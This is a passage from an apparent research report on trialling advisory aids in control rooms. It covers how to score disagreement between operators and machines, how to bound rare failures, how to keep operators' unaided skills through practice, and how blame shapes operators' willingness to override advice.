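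This design suits organisations that intend to introduce an aid everywhere but cannot train everyone at once. It also avoids taking the aid away from people who have come to depend on it. Its main weakness is that more rooms gain the aid during the year, so researchers have to separate its effect from any growth in traffic or operator experience over the same period. By December, only one room would still be without the aid for comparison. Staff in the waiting rooms may also hear about the aid's advice from colleagues elsewhere. Few organisations have six control rooms. AEMO has two, so it would have to introduce the aid team by team or join a trial with other grid operators.

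Both designs expose real operators, and the public, to wrong advice, so the machine should first do well in replay, simulation and shadow mode. Bluebird has not reached this stage. Procter and Rouncefield write that the details of how such machines might enter operations "remain unspecified", but they describe two possible arrangements. Either the machine controls the sector and a controller supervises it, or the controller stays in charge and accepts or rejects the machine's recommendations. A trial that showed advice on some shifts would test only the second arrangement. To test the first, researchers would have to compare shifts on which the machine controlled real aircraft with shifts on which people did.

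## How are disagreements scored, and how many cases are enough?

Suppose a shadow trial covers one air traffic sector around the clock. Every ten minutes, researchers reset the machine to match the real traffic, then record whether the controller and the machine each intervene (give an aircraft a new instruction) or wait. After about a week, they have 1,000 decision points.

| | Machine intervened | Machine waited | Total |
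|---|---|---|---|
| Controller intervened | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Controller waited | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

### Raw agreement and kappa

The controller and the machine made the same choice in 920 cases, so their raw agreement is 92 per cent. Most of that agreement comes from the 850 cases in which neither acted. A machine that never intervened would still agree with the controller 90 per cent of the time.

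Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement according to *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if the two chose independently, each intervening as often as before. Both would intervene in 0.10 × 0.12 of cases and both would wait in 0.90 × 0.88, so *P*ₑ is 0.804. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.59, whereas a machine that never intervened would score zero.

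The controller and the machine disagreed 80 times, nearly as often as the controller intervened (100 times), but a reader can't work this out from the 92 per cent and 0.59 alone. In 30 of these disagreements, only the controller acted, and the machine may have missed a conflict. In the other 50, only the machine acted. The 70 cases where both intervened may also include disagreements, because one may have turned an aircraft while the other stopped its climb.

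Kappa also depends heavily on how often anyone intervenes. In a quieter week, the same 80 disagreements might occur with only 10 joint interventions. Raw agreement would still be 92 per cent, but kappa would fall to 0.16. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* treats such drops as a paradox and finds another measure, AC1, more stable. AC1 would be about 0.9 in both weeks, but that stability may not be an advantage here, because in the quiet week the two acted together in only 10 of the 90 cases in which either acted.

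Publishing all four counts is safer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends this for medical tests in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), along with separate agreement figures for positive and negative results. In the example, the machine matched 70 per cent of the controller's interventions and 94 per cent of the decisions to wait.

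Researchers also need to know how well two controllers agree on the same cases. Controllers in the MUFASA experiment rejected about a quarter of their own earlier solutions, according to TU Delft, so perfect agreement is unrealistic.

### Agreement is not correctness

If researchers treat the controller's choice as the right answer, the controller scores 100 per cent by definition, and the machine has 30 misses and 50 false alarms. A perfect machine would be marked wrong every time the controller made a mistake.

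The FDA illustrates this with invented results for 220 patients, 51 of whom have a disease. An old test misdiagnoses 15 patients and a new one misdiagnoses 8. The two tests disagree on 9 patients, and the new test is right about 8 of them. Anyone who used the old test as the standard would count 9 errors against the new test and none against the old one, and would overlook the 7 patients whom both tests got wrong.

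### Asking experts who was right

In adjudication, experts review the cases in which human and machine disagreed. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) used this method for 461 visits to an American online urgent care clinic. An AI questioned each patient by text chat and recommended a diagnosis and treatment. A physician then saw the patient by video and could scroll down to read the recommendations. The AI and the physician agreed in 262 visits and differed in 199.

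Four experienced physicians reviewed all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the agreements. Each case went to two of them, who independently graded the AI's and the physician's decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. Grading a case took about 20 minutes, and a third reviewer joined if the first two's grades were more than one step apart. In the analysis, each reviewed agreement counted about three times, to represent the agreements that nobody reviewed.

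The AI's decision got the better grade in 20.8 per cent of visits and the physician's in 11.3 per cent. In about a tenth of visits, both got the same below-optimal grade, which a count of who did better would not show. But the reviewers knew which decisions were the AI's, and employees of the company that makes the AI carried out the adjudication. The study also left out 133 visits in which the AI's confidence was too low for it to make full recommendations.

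In an air traffic control trial, researchers could hide from reviewers which decision was the machine's by writing both decisions in the same format and labelling them A and B in random order. Reviewers might still recognise the machine's style, which researchers can check by asking them to guess which decision is which.

Reviewers should also not know what happened next. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) asked 191 Dutch doctors to judge the care in four written cases, with a randomly chosen ending or none. The table shows the share who called the care adequate.

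| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, which described excellent care for a headache, the outcome made no difference. Doctors who read a bad ending to the abdominal pain case also put the chance of such an ending at 32 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for those who read no ending. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was.

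In a shadow trial, this bias would affect the controller's scores more than the machine's, because only the controller's decision has a real outcome. Most traffic passes without incident, so reviewers who saw the outcome would usually be too generous to the controller, but probably too harsh after a near miss. Reviewers should therefore see the radar picture, flight plans and instructions only up to the decision point.

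Many cases have several acceptable answers. It may be safe either to turn one aircraft or to stop the other's climb, so reviewers need to be able to approve both. They could list the acceptable actions before seeing either decision, so that the machine's choice doesn't influence the standard. Where experts disagree, any single "right" answer is doubtful. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes this point using 500 chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists. When the correct label is uncertain, even an independent expert scores worse against it. Researchers can report the cases on which reviewers disagree separately from the rest.

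They should also report how often reviewers agree. Zeltzer's reviewers had an average kappa of 0.756, but Carvell and colleagues found that Bluebird's instructors agreed only moderately when marking whole simulator runs. If two reviewers each spent 20 minutes on every one of the 80 disagreements, they would need about 53 hours in total.

### Forty-five against twenty-five

Suppose the reviewers prefer the machine's decision in 45 of the 80 disagreements, the controller's in 25 and neither in 10. Since both faced the same cases, a paired test (McNemar's test) can compare the two counts directly:

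*z* = (45 − 25) / √(45 + 25) ≈ 2.4.

The ten ties are excluded. If neither were better, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in about two of every hundred trials. This is fairly good evidence that reviewers prefer the machine's decisions where the two differ.

The test is valid only if the 70 preferences are independent. If they came in groups of five, each from a single storm or rush hour, there would be only 14 independent episodes. Split nine to five, these would give a *z* of only 1.1, which could easily be chance. A slight preference also takes many cases to detect. If reviewers truly favoured the machine 55 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 780 clear preferences, or some 11,000 decision points, for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result.

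A reliable preference for the machine's decisions does not show that the machine is safe. It may have saved a minute's flying in each of the 45 cases, but in one of the 25 it may have given an instruction that would have led to a collision. Reviewers should therefore grade severity as well as say which decision they prefer.

The 920 agreements may also contain shared mistakes. Suppose the decision that reviewers liked less was an error in all 70 cases. With no shared errors, the controller made 45 mistakes and the machine 25, so the controller erred 1.8 times as often. With 100 shared errors, the totals are 145 and 125, and the controller erred only 1.16 times as often. Reviewing only the disagreements can show which side is right more often but not by what factor, so the FDA advises checking at least a sample of the agreements.

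Its guidance also warns against "correcting" the original table with the reviewers' verdicts. If researchers changed the controller's answer wherever reviewers sided with the machine, apparent agreement would rise from 92 to 96.5 per cent. Settling the 80 disagreements by coin toss would raise it almost as much, to about 96 per cent.

### No dangerous recommendations in 1,000 cases

Suppose the reviewers check all 1,000 cases and find no dangerous recommendation from the machine. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3, so the upper 95 per cent bound on the rate is

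3 / *n*.

This is the rule of three, which drug researchers use for side effects that no patient in a trial had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. For 1,000 cases the bound is 0.3 per cent. At one decision every ten minutes, that would still allow about three dangerous recommendations a week in a single sector.

Researchers would need about 300,000 independent cases with no dangerous recommendation to show that the rate of such recommendations is below 1 in 100,000. Collecting these cases from one sector at ten-minute intervals would take almost six years. If one recommendation were dangerous, they would need about 470,000 cases. The software would also have to stay the same throughout, and few developers would leave it unchanged for six years.

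*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms before relying on a count of zero. If the reviewers examined only the 80 disagreements among 1,000 cases, their count of zero dangerous recommendations covers only those 80. If they examined all 1,000 but would recognise only half of all dangerous recommendations, the bound doubles to 0.6 per cent.

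### What stress scenarios add

Bluebird's digital twin can simulate a single sector at about 50 times real speed, according to Pepper and colleagues, so the six years would take about six weeks. Most of that time would be spent simulating ordinary traffic, whereas stress scenarios concentrate on the rare situations in which a machine is most likely to fail.

Suppose researchers worry about one aircraft's radar data freezing during a storm, which happens at one decision point in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 ordinary cases would probably not include it, but researchers can run 1,000 varied versions of it in a simulator. If the machine makes no dangerous recommendations in those runs, the rule of three puts its failure rate in that situation below 0.3 per cent. Multiplying that by the 1 in 10,000 chance of the situation arising gives an upper limit of three dangerous recommendations from that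 cause in 10 million decisions.

That figure assumes that the simulated storms resemble real ones and that the 1,000 versions differ enough to count as separate tests. It also depends on how often radar data freezes. If the true rate is ten times higher than assumed, the bound is ten times too low. The calculation covers only this one danger. The bound for ordinary traffic is still 0.3 per cent, and no scenario includes a failure that nobody thought of.

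Results from stress scenarios should stay separate from results on normal traffic. Adding hundreds of storms to a week of normal traffic would make the machine's overall failure rate meaningless. But leaving out difficult cases, as the FDA points out, gives an overly optimistic picture of performance in actual use.

### Scoring the operator and the aid together

All these measures compare the operator with the machine. To evaluate parallel advice, researchers also need to know how well the two do together.

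Signal detection measures show that acceptance rates are a poor guide to reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as how often a person takes the AI's recommendation when their own answer was different. Cases in which the two agree do not count, because nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI or their own judgement. Researchers therefore have to find out what the operator would have decided alone, for example by recording a decision before the advice appears.

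They then compare the person's results with two others. The baseline is the result of always following the AI or always following one's own answer, whichever is better. The benchmark is the result an ideal decision maker would get by using all the available information to choose between the two answers each time.

Suppose the reviewers' verdicts are correct, and controllers see the machine's advice in the 70 cases with a clear preference. Always following the machine gives 45 right answers, which is the baseline. The benchmark is 70 if the information on the screen is always enough to tell who is right. If the controllers follow the machine in 40 cases and are right in 30 of them, then keep their own answer in the other 30 and are right in 15, they get 45 right answers, no better than the baseline.

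Guo and colleagues' method shows why by comparing the controllers with an ideal decision maker who also followed the machine exactly 40 times, and who would get 65 right. Of the 25 more right answers the controllers could have had, they lost five by relying on the machine slightly too little and 20 by following it in the wrong cases. Telling them to trust it more would recover few of these answers, so they need help recognising when it is wrong.

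Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with multiple-choice questions from an American law school admission test. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it too much, but this harmed their performance much less than misjudging which questions to follow it on. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little from consulting them. That experiment was therefore poorly suited to showing whether people and AI can do better together.

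### Combined performance in experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. The differences in the table are in standard deviations, and a positive figure means the combination did better.

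| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes the pattern more convincing. In the second analysis, removing outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses.

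Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that people working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (effect size +0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one example, an AI was right 73 per cent of the time at both identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. On the reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was less than the AI's own score. This may be because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an operator who loses skill may also become worse at using the aid.

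The experiments may underestimate what people can do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers from 2024. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten papers had conditions where people were told the right answer after each case. When people received both explanations and this feedback, the person and machine together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (+0.30, though the interval included zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (−0.31). No study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments may explain this result.

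Operators work with an aid for years, which gives them more chance to learn its weaknesses. But they get little feedback when an intervention prevents the problem. After the trial, trainers could fill part of this gap by showing operators the verdicts on the disagreements.

When a control room cannot let the machine act alone, for legal or safety reasons, it must choose between operators with the aid and operators without it. On average, people in the experiments performed better with an aid. However, the 2026 analysis excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which many control rooms use. Both analyses also measured average performance. An aid that slightly improved 999 decisions and caused one collision could still raise the average, so trials need to report severe errors separately.

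## What practice keeps operators able to work without the aid?

Even if an aid improves average performance, a control room needs operators who can work without it. Operators can practise this in a simulator, on real shifts with the aid off, or in their heads. Nobody appears to have compared these methods on working operators who use a modern advisory aid. The closest experiments trained students to start up an imaginary wastewater plant.

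### Restarting a wastewater plant

Start-up suits this kind of experiment because operators seldom do it and have to get the order and timing of the steps right. In the simulation, called WaTrSim, a student separates waste water into fresh water and gas by setting valves, waiting for tanks to fill and switching on heaters. The student has three or four minutes and must also report the level of one tank every 50 seconds.

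Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, ran three experiments with 80 engineering students in each. In the first, the start-up had 13 steps in a fixed order. The second added steps that depended on the temperature of the heaters, and the third added a second sequence to run alongside the first. Everyone trained for two hours in the first week. In the second week, three of the four groups had a refresher of about half an hour:

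- The practice group started the plant four times and could consult the manual.
- The skill test group started it once from memory, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them.
- The symbolic rehearsal group did computer exercises, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a faulty sequence, without running the plant.

In the third week, everyone started the plant without help. The table shows the mistakes on the first attempt as a share of all possible mistakes. Straight after training, the groups had averaged between 11 and 27 per cent.

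| Refresher | Fixed order | Steps that depend on temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Across the three experiments, refreshers reduced mistakes, and practice reduced them more than the skill test did. The skill test and symbolic rehearsal did not differ significantly. But the practice group had four runs with a manual and the skill test group had one run without a manual, so practice may have reduced mistakes more because that group did more runs.

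Students could lose much of their ability to run the plant in two weeks. In the first experiment, those without a refresher produced 337 litres of gas after training and 83 litres at the end. In the second, the symbolic rehearsal group averaged less than one litre, compared with 160 for the skill test group. Knowing the steps seems to have helped students little if they could not carry them out in time.

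People regained the lost skill quickly once they started again. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, tested 76 students on the fixed sequence two weeks after training. On the first attempt, those who had practised during the two weeks produced about 265 litres and the others about 140. By the third attempt, the groups no longer differed significantly. A refresher therefore matters most when the first attempt counts, as it usually does in an emergency.

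Before the test, half of the students did a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel. This stress did not reduce their output, but they reported the tank level less often. Grid operators under pressure might deal with the main fault and forget to check the other lines.

These students were all beginners, and two weeks is much shorter than the gap between real emergencies. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) reviews 58 studies and concludes that any refresher is better than none. It also describes a project in which the skill that faded most, despite practice, was a simple, standardised one with which operators had the most experience. Managers could therefore easily misjudge which skills will fade.

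### Working with the aid off

Volz (2018), in a thesis at Iowa State University, compared three schedules of aided and unaided work. Students new to flight planning calculated headings, flight times and fuel in five sessions, two weeks apart. One group always worked by hand. Another alternated between working by hand and using an aid. The third worked by hand in the first and last sessions and used the aid in the three between.

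Performance declined most in the group that had used the aid three times in a row, less in the alternating group, and least in the group that always worked by hand. The first group also reported the highest workload. This suggests occasional unaided work helps. But by the end the three groups had done the task by hand two, three and five times, so the comparison partly measures how much they had learned. Thirteen of the 59 students also dropped out.

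Volz also interviewed pilots, who described a way to practise with the aid on. They estimate the answer roughly, let the software calculate it exactly, and recheck the inputs if the two don't match. A grid operator could do the same by guessing the flow on a line after a switching action before looking at the aid's forecast. Guessing takes a few seconds and practises the skill operators need to notice a wrong answer.

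In a loss-of-aid drill, an instructor removes the aid without warning during a simulated event. In a harder version, the aid stays on the screen but freezes, so the crew must first notice that it has stopped working. The operators in Ohio did not notice for well over an hour. Direct evidence on such drills is lacking. The closest evidence comes from experiments, described in a review by Klostermann and colleagues, in which trainers deliberately disrupted how teams usually coordinated. When tested after a period without practice, those teams performed better than the others. The review found no studies of refresher training for whole teams, although teams run most control rooms.

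The table compares the main forms of practice. The last two rows are based more on reasoning than on experiments.

| Form of practice | What it mainly maintains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulator session | Manual and cognitive skill in emergencies; teamwork | Faults that nobody thought to simulate |
| Mental or symbolic rehearsal | Knowledge of the steps and their order | Timing and divided attention |
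| Skill test | Recalling and carrying out a procedure unprompted | Correction, unless an instructor adds it |
| Scheduled work with the aid off | Noticing, diagnosis and planning in ordinary conditions | Rare emergencies |
| Loss-of-aid drill | Noticing the failure and taking over in mid-event | Long periods of unaided work |

### What the rules require

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require operators at nuclear power reactors to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Operators also follow a continuous requalification programme in cycles of up to two years, with a written examination and an annual operating test.

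The rules list tasks for operators to practise every year, including start-up, controlling the feedwater by hand, and responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power. Operators practise others every two years, such as responding to the failure of an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can do these on a simulator. If an evaluation clearly shows the need, the operator must receive accelerated retraining. A plant can replace the list with its own programme if the regulator approves it.

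Plants normally run the tests themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to examine each operator during the six-year licence, but in 1993 it proposed ending that requirement, according to the Federal Register (1994). The NRC can still run the tests itself, and its inspectors check the plants' tests and simulators.

These rules test some unaided performance, because operators must control feedwater by hand and cope with failed automation. The eCFR also lists recognising alarms and interpreting instruments among the skills to test. But the rules do not require anyone to switch off an advisory aid. What the eCFR calls a "plant-referenced" simulator models the systems operators use in the real control room. If a plant installs a diagnostic aid, its simulator will probably have one too, and operators could pass every test with the aid on. The minimum shift requirement is also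 based on hours worked, whether or not an aid did the diagnosis.

Under European Union licensing regulation 2015/340, air traffic controllers can go no more than 90 days without working in the role their licence covers, and each unit must set a minimum number of hours. Refresher training must cover abnormal and emergency situations, which can include equipment failure. The organisations that employ controllers choose the exercises, so whether anyone practises without automated conflict detection depends on the unit.

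In North America, the training standard PER-005-2 requires employers to verify at least once that grid operators can do their assigned tasks. Those responsible for certain critical limits must also have emergency training that uses simulation. Another standard, EOP-008-2, requires a yearly test of switching to back-up control, which must run for at least two hours. The back-up may run the same aid, so this test is not necessarily a drill in working without it. Neither standard requires operators to show that they can work without advice.

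Aviation has the most explicit policy on unaided practice. In a 2013 safety alert, the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when appropriate, such as when workload is low. The alert is only advice, but Casner and colleagues note that many airlines let pilots occasionally switch off the automation to practise.

The evidence that the policy works is indirect. *Flying the Needles* (2016), the study of 126 airline pilots mentioned earlier, linked recent practice to better hand-flying. But it compared pilots who already differed in how much they practised, so it does not show what happens when an airline asks for more practice. Most control rooms also need to practise different skills from hand-flying, because their aids mostly do cognitive work, such as diagnosis and planning. To follow aviation's example, they would need to hide the aid's diagnosis and plan during practice, as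 well as have operators work the switches.

### How to measure fading

Asking operators whether they have kept their skills is not enough. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which pilots believed they were still highly skilled but flew every manoeuvre below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Written tests can mislead too. In the study by Kluge and colleagues, students with and without a refresher scored about the same on a knowledge test, although their first start-ups had differed widely. But they took the test after five start-ups, which may have reminded both groups of the answers.

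A better method is to test operators in a simulator before the aid arrives and test them again later with the aid off. Each version of the test must be different but equally hard, so that nobody can learn the answers. For this reason, ten Hove and colleagues prepared four versions of a busy traffic scenario. Controllers who scored below 6 out of 10 had to train until they reached that score. Only the first attempt should count, because skill can return within minutes.

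Each repeat test is also practice, so frequent testing will make skill seem to last longer than it does. A control room can reduce this problem by testing some operators after three months and others only after six. For trainees who have always had the aid, the baseline can be qualified operators' scores from before the control room had it.

The limit that triggers retraining should depend on what the job requires, not on how far an operator's score has fallen. An operator who drops from 95 to 85 may still be safer than one who has always scored 74. The limit also has to allow for chance. If the limit is 75 and an operator's scores typically vary by five points (one standard deviation) from test to test, someone whose true level is 80 will fail about one time in six. After a narrow failure, a second test is fairer than immediate retraining.

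### A schedule for one crew

The following schedule depends on an assumed rate of decay. Suppose that a crew scores 90 out of 100 for unaided diagnosis and planning just after practice, and would eventually fall to 50 without any. Assume that it loses half of those 40 points in 48 days, the rough half-life for cognitive skills given earlier. After *t* days, its score is

50 + 40 × 2^(−*t*/48).

If the limit is 75, the crew reaches it after about 33 days. Practising every four weeks keeps the lowest score at about 77.

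| When | What the crew does |
|---|---|
| Before the aid arrives | Two baseline tests, because one could be unusually good or bad |
| Every four weeks | One hour of diagnosis and planning with the aid off |
| Every 12 weeks | A loss-of-aid drill instead of that month's session |
| Every 24 weeks | A scored test with the aid off, just before that month's session or drill |
| After a confirmed score below 75 | Retraining, then another test |

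The test comes just before the month's practice because skill should be lowest then. The sessions and drills take about 13 hours a year, not counting the tests.

The interval between sessions depends heavily on the assumed rate of skill loss. With a half-life of 106 days, the estimate for physical skills, the crew could wait ten weeks between sessions. Aided work probably provides some practice too, which would lengthen the interval. The crew's own scores should therefore replace the assumed rate as soon as possible. If the crew scored 85 after four weeks, the half-life would be about 145 days and a session every 14 weeks would be enough. A manager should wait for several such scores before making sessions less frequent.

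### What unaided practice costs

Switching off a good aid during real work can make that work less safe. Suppose a crew makes 4 serious errors in every 10,000 decisions with the aid and 10 without it. Working one shift in 20 unaided then adds 0.3 errors per 10,000 decisions overall. Now suppose the aid is out of action 1 per cent of the time, and that without practice the crew would make 40 errors per 10,000 decisions during those outages instead of 10. The practice then prevents 0.3 errors per 10,000 decisions overall, the same number as it causes.

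With a more reliable aid, unaided shifts in this example would do more harm than good unless they also helped operators catch wrong advice. This is a strong reason to do most unaided practice in a simulator. On real shifts, operators can practise at quiet times while a colleague watches the aid and speaks up if it shows something urgent. Even then, an unaided grid operator may choose a safe plan that is more expensive than the one the aid would have found.

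Crews who train on simulators get good at handling the faults they rehearse but may, like Casner's pilots, still be caught out by others. Varied and unpredictable exercises should help, but instructors need time to write them.

Software may make simulator training cheaper. In October 2026, Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported that the companies Nuclearn and GSE Solutions plan to let instructors write scenarios in ordinary language and receive automatic summaries of how trainees did. Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data to build decision support for operators. If the simulator misrepresents a fault, the operators and an aid built on its data could both learn the same wrong response, and neither would catch the other's mistake.

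### Which skills to keep

Some skills are not worth the hours needed to maintain them. To choose which to maintain, a control room can first estimate whether losing the aid could cause harm before the aid is restored or other help arrives. An overloaded line may disconnect within minutes, so every grid operator needs to be able to diagnose an overload from the network diagram. If a tool that plans tomorrow's switching fails, a support team has hours to run the calculations, so a few specialists could keep that skill for everyone.

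A skill may also be worth keeping because operators need it to judge the aid's advice. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs of Field and Control Room Operators* describes operators explaining the plant's behaviour by cause and effect and mentally simulating what it will do next. Someone who can't do this has little basis for questioning a recommendation. But operators don't need to calculate the flow on every line by hand if they can estimate it well enough to notice an absurd figure.

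Some skills that look obsolete support other skills. A controller who no longer scans the traffic because software flags the conflicts may lose "the picture" and, as a result, the ability to plan. Before dropping such a skill, a control room could let a few operators stop practising it and see whether they get worse at diagnosing problems and planning without the aid.

For a control room to keep a skill, its trainees have to learn it too. The pilots Volz interviewed thought it vital to learn flight planning by hand before using software, because planning by hand had taught them what a reasonable answer looks like.

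## What makes it possible for an operator to overrule the advice and say so?

An operator who can still spot bad advice may follow it anyway, because objecting can have worse consequences for the operator than going along. Whether the operator objects depends largely on who gets blamed when a decision turns out badly.

### A threshold set by blame

Suppose an operator suspects that a recommendation is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that overriding it is right, *Bo* the blame for a wrong override, and *Bf* the blame for wrongly following the aid. Overriding brings an expected blame of (1 − *p*) × *Bo*, and following brings *p* × *Bf*. An operator who wants as little blame as possible will therefore override only when

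*p* > *Bo* / (*Bo* + *Bf*).

If a wrong override brings three times as much blame as wrongly following the aid, the threshold is 75 per cent.

The same formula works with harm in place of blame. If following bad advice does nine times as much harm as refusing good advice, the operator should override whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. When *p* is between 10 and 75 per cent, an operator who is avoiding blame will follow advice they ought to reject.

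An operator with a reliable aid will find it very hard to become 75 per cent sure that a recommendation is wrong. If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the odds against any one being wrong start at 49 to 1. To raise the probability of error to 10 per cent, the operator needs evidence about five times as likely to appear when the advice is wrong as when it is right, and one odd reading might be enough. To raise it to 75 per cent, the evidence has to be 147 times as likely, which is close to proof.

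Blame also depends on whether anyone notices the mistake. Suppose both mistakes bring equal blame, but managers investigate every override and notice only half of the cases in which an operator wrongly followed the aid. Overriding then carries less risk of blame only if the aid is more than 67 per cent likely to be wrong, instead of 50.

Even a correct override can bring blame, because the event it prevented never happens. If an operator cuts off a suburb to save the grid, the public sees only the power cut. In the three-to-one example, if a correct override brings half as much blame as wrongly following the aid, the threshold for overriding rises to 86 per cent. If it brings equal blame, the operator has nothing to gain from overriding, however sure they are.

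The formula exaggerates, because operators also care about the public and about doing the job well, but it helps to compare remedies. Managers could lower the threshold by punishing people who follow wrong advice, but those people would then have a reason to hide their mistakes. A better approach is to stop blaming operators for honest mistakes, whether they followed wrong advice or overruled right advice, which leaves them free to weigh the harm.

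### Whom people blame

Most experiments on blame have used written cases about doctors. In a 2021 experiment, the legal scholars Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a cancer patient. When an AI had recommended the standard treatment, people were more forgiving of a doctor who accepted the advice than of one who rejected it. When the AI had recommended an unusual treatment, they were no more forgiving of a doctor who rejected the advice than of one who accepted it. People seemed to give credit both for following the AI and for following normal practice. An operator who overrides an aid would lose the first kind of credit, and would get the second only by following the written procedure.

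Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues compared the two kinds of mistake more directly in 2025. Their participants acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed the flag, 73 per cent sided with the patient. When the AI had missed it too, 50 per cent did. With no AI involved, 56 per cent did. If those shares are a fair measure of blame, a radiologist trying to minimise blame would overrule the AI only when more than about 59 per cent sure that it was wrong. In a second case, about lung cancer, the threshold was about 55 per cent.

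These ratios are much lower than three to one. Following a machine also doesn't fully excuse people. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that people blamed the driver more than the car when the two shared control and both made a mistake.

None of this research measured the blame that operators face. They answer first to managers, investigators and regulators, who know the job better than a jury does but have their own reasons to prefer one explanation of an accident over another. A company that has just bought an expensive aid may find it easier to fault the operator who ignored it than to fault the aid.

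### Authority in writing

Grid operators have unusually clear authority. North American reliability standards require a transmission operator to act, or to instruct others to act, to keep its area reliable, including by shedding load, which means cutting off some customers to save the rest of the network. An operator who had to get an executive's approval first could easily run out of time.

After the 2003 blackout that began in Ohio, the US-Canadian task force asked legislators and regulators to protect operators from lawsuits when they shed load under approved guidelines, and to state publicly that doing so is not a sign of failure. The task force wanted to reduce the blame operators face for an override, even when the override was correct.

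Operators use this authority. Early on 15 February 2021, generators across Texas were failing in extreme cold, and the grid's frequency stayed dangerously low for more than four minutes. After nine minutes, more generators would have disconnected automatically. The operators at ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, ordered utilities to cut customers off, and the grid survived. The cuts lasted for days, and many people died in the cold. Much of the public anger was directed at ERCOT's leaders, and its board dismissed the chief executive within three weeks.

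US regulations similarly allow a nuclear plant to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if public safety immediately requires it and no action the licence permits would be enough. A licensed senior operator can approve this without waiting for the regulator.

Written authority helps operators only if they know they need it, and the operators in Ohio thought their network was normal. The Texan case shows that people will take a drastic step when the rules support it. It does not show that they will do so against a machine's advice, because the Texan operators were not overruling software either.

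A rule for an aid would have to allow the operator to reject any recommendation without permission. The screen design should match the rule. If accepting a recommendation takes one click, but rejecting it takes a typed explanation and a supervisor's approval, the operator has the authority in theory but faces extra steps every time they use it.

### Speaking up during the shift

In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators concluded that the other two crew members either had not understood how serious the fuel shortage was or had failed to communicate this to the captain.

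Airlines responded to accidents like this with crew resource management, which trains crews to work as a team. Junior members learn to state a concern plainly, propose an action and ask for a decision. Captains learn to invite objections. In a control room, an operator might say, "The tool wants to open this switch, but I think it will overload the northern line. Can we check before we do it?"

The training changes how people behave in exercises. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published studies in 2001 and found that participants generally liked it, learned from it and worked together better afterwards. They could not establish that it had made flying safer, partly because accidents are so rare. It has not made everyone speak up. In a study published in 2012, Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline, who reported keeping quiet in about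 half of the situations in which they thought they should speak up.

An operator may find it harder to challenge an aid's recommendation once the shift supervisor has endorsed it, because that means disagreeing with the supervisor as well as the software. Supervisors can avoid this by asking for the operator's opinion before giving their own.

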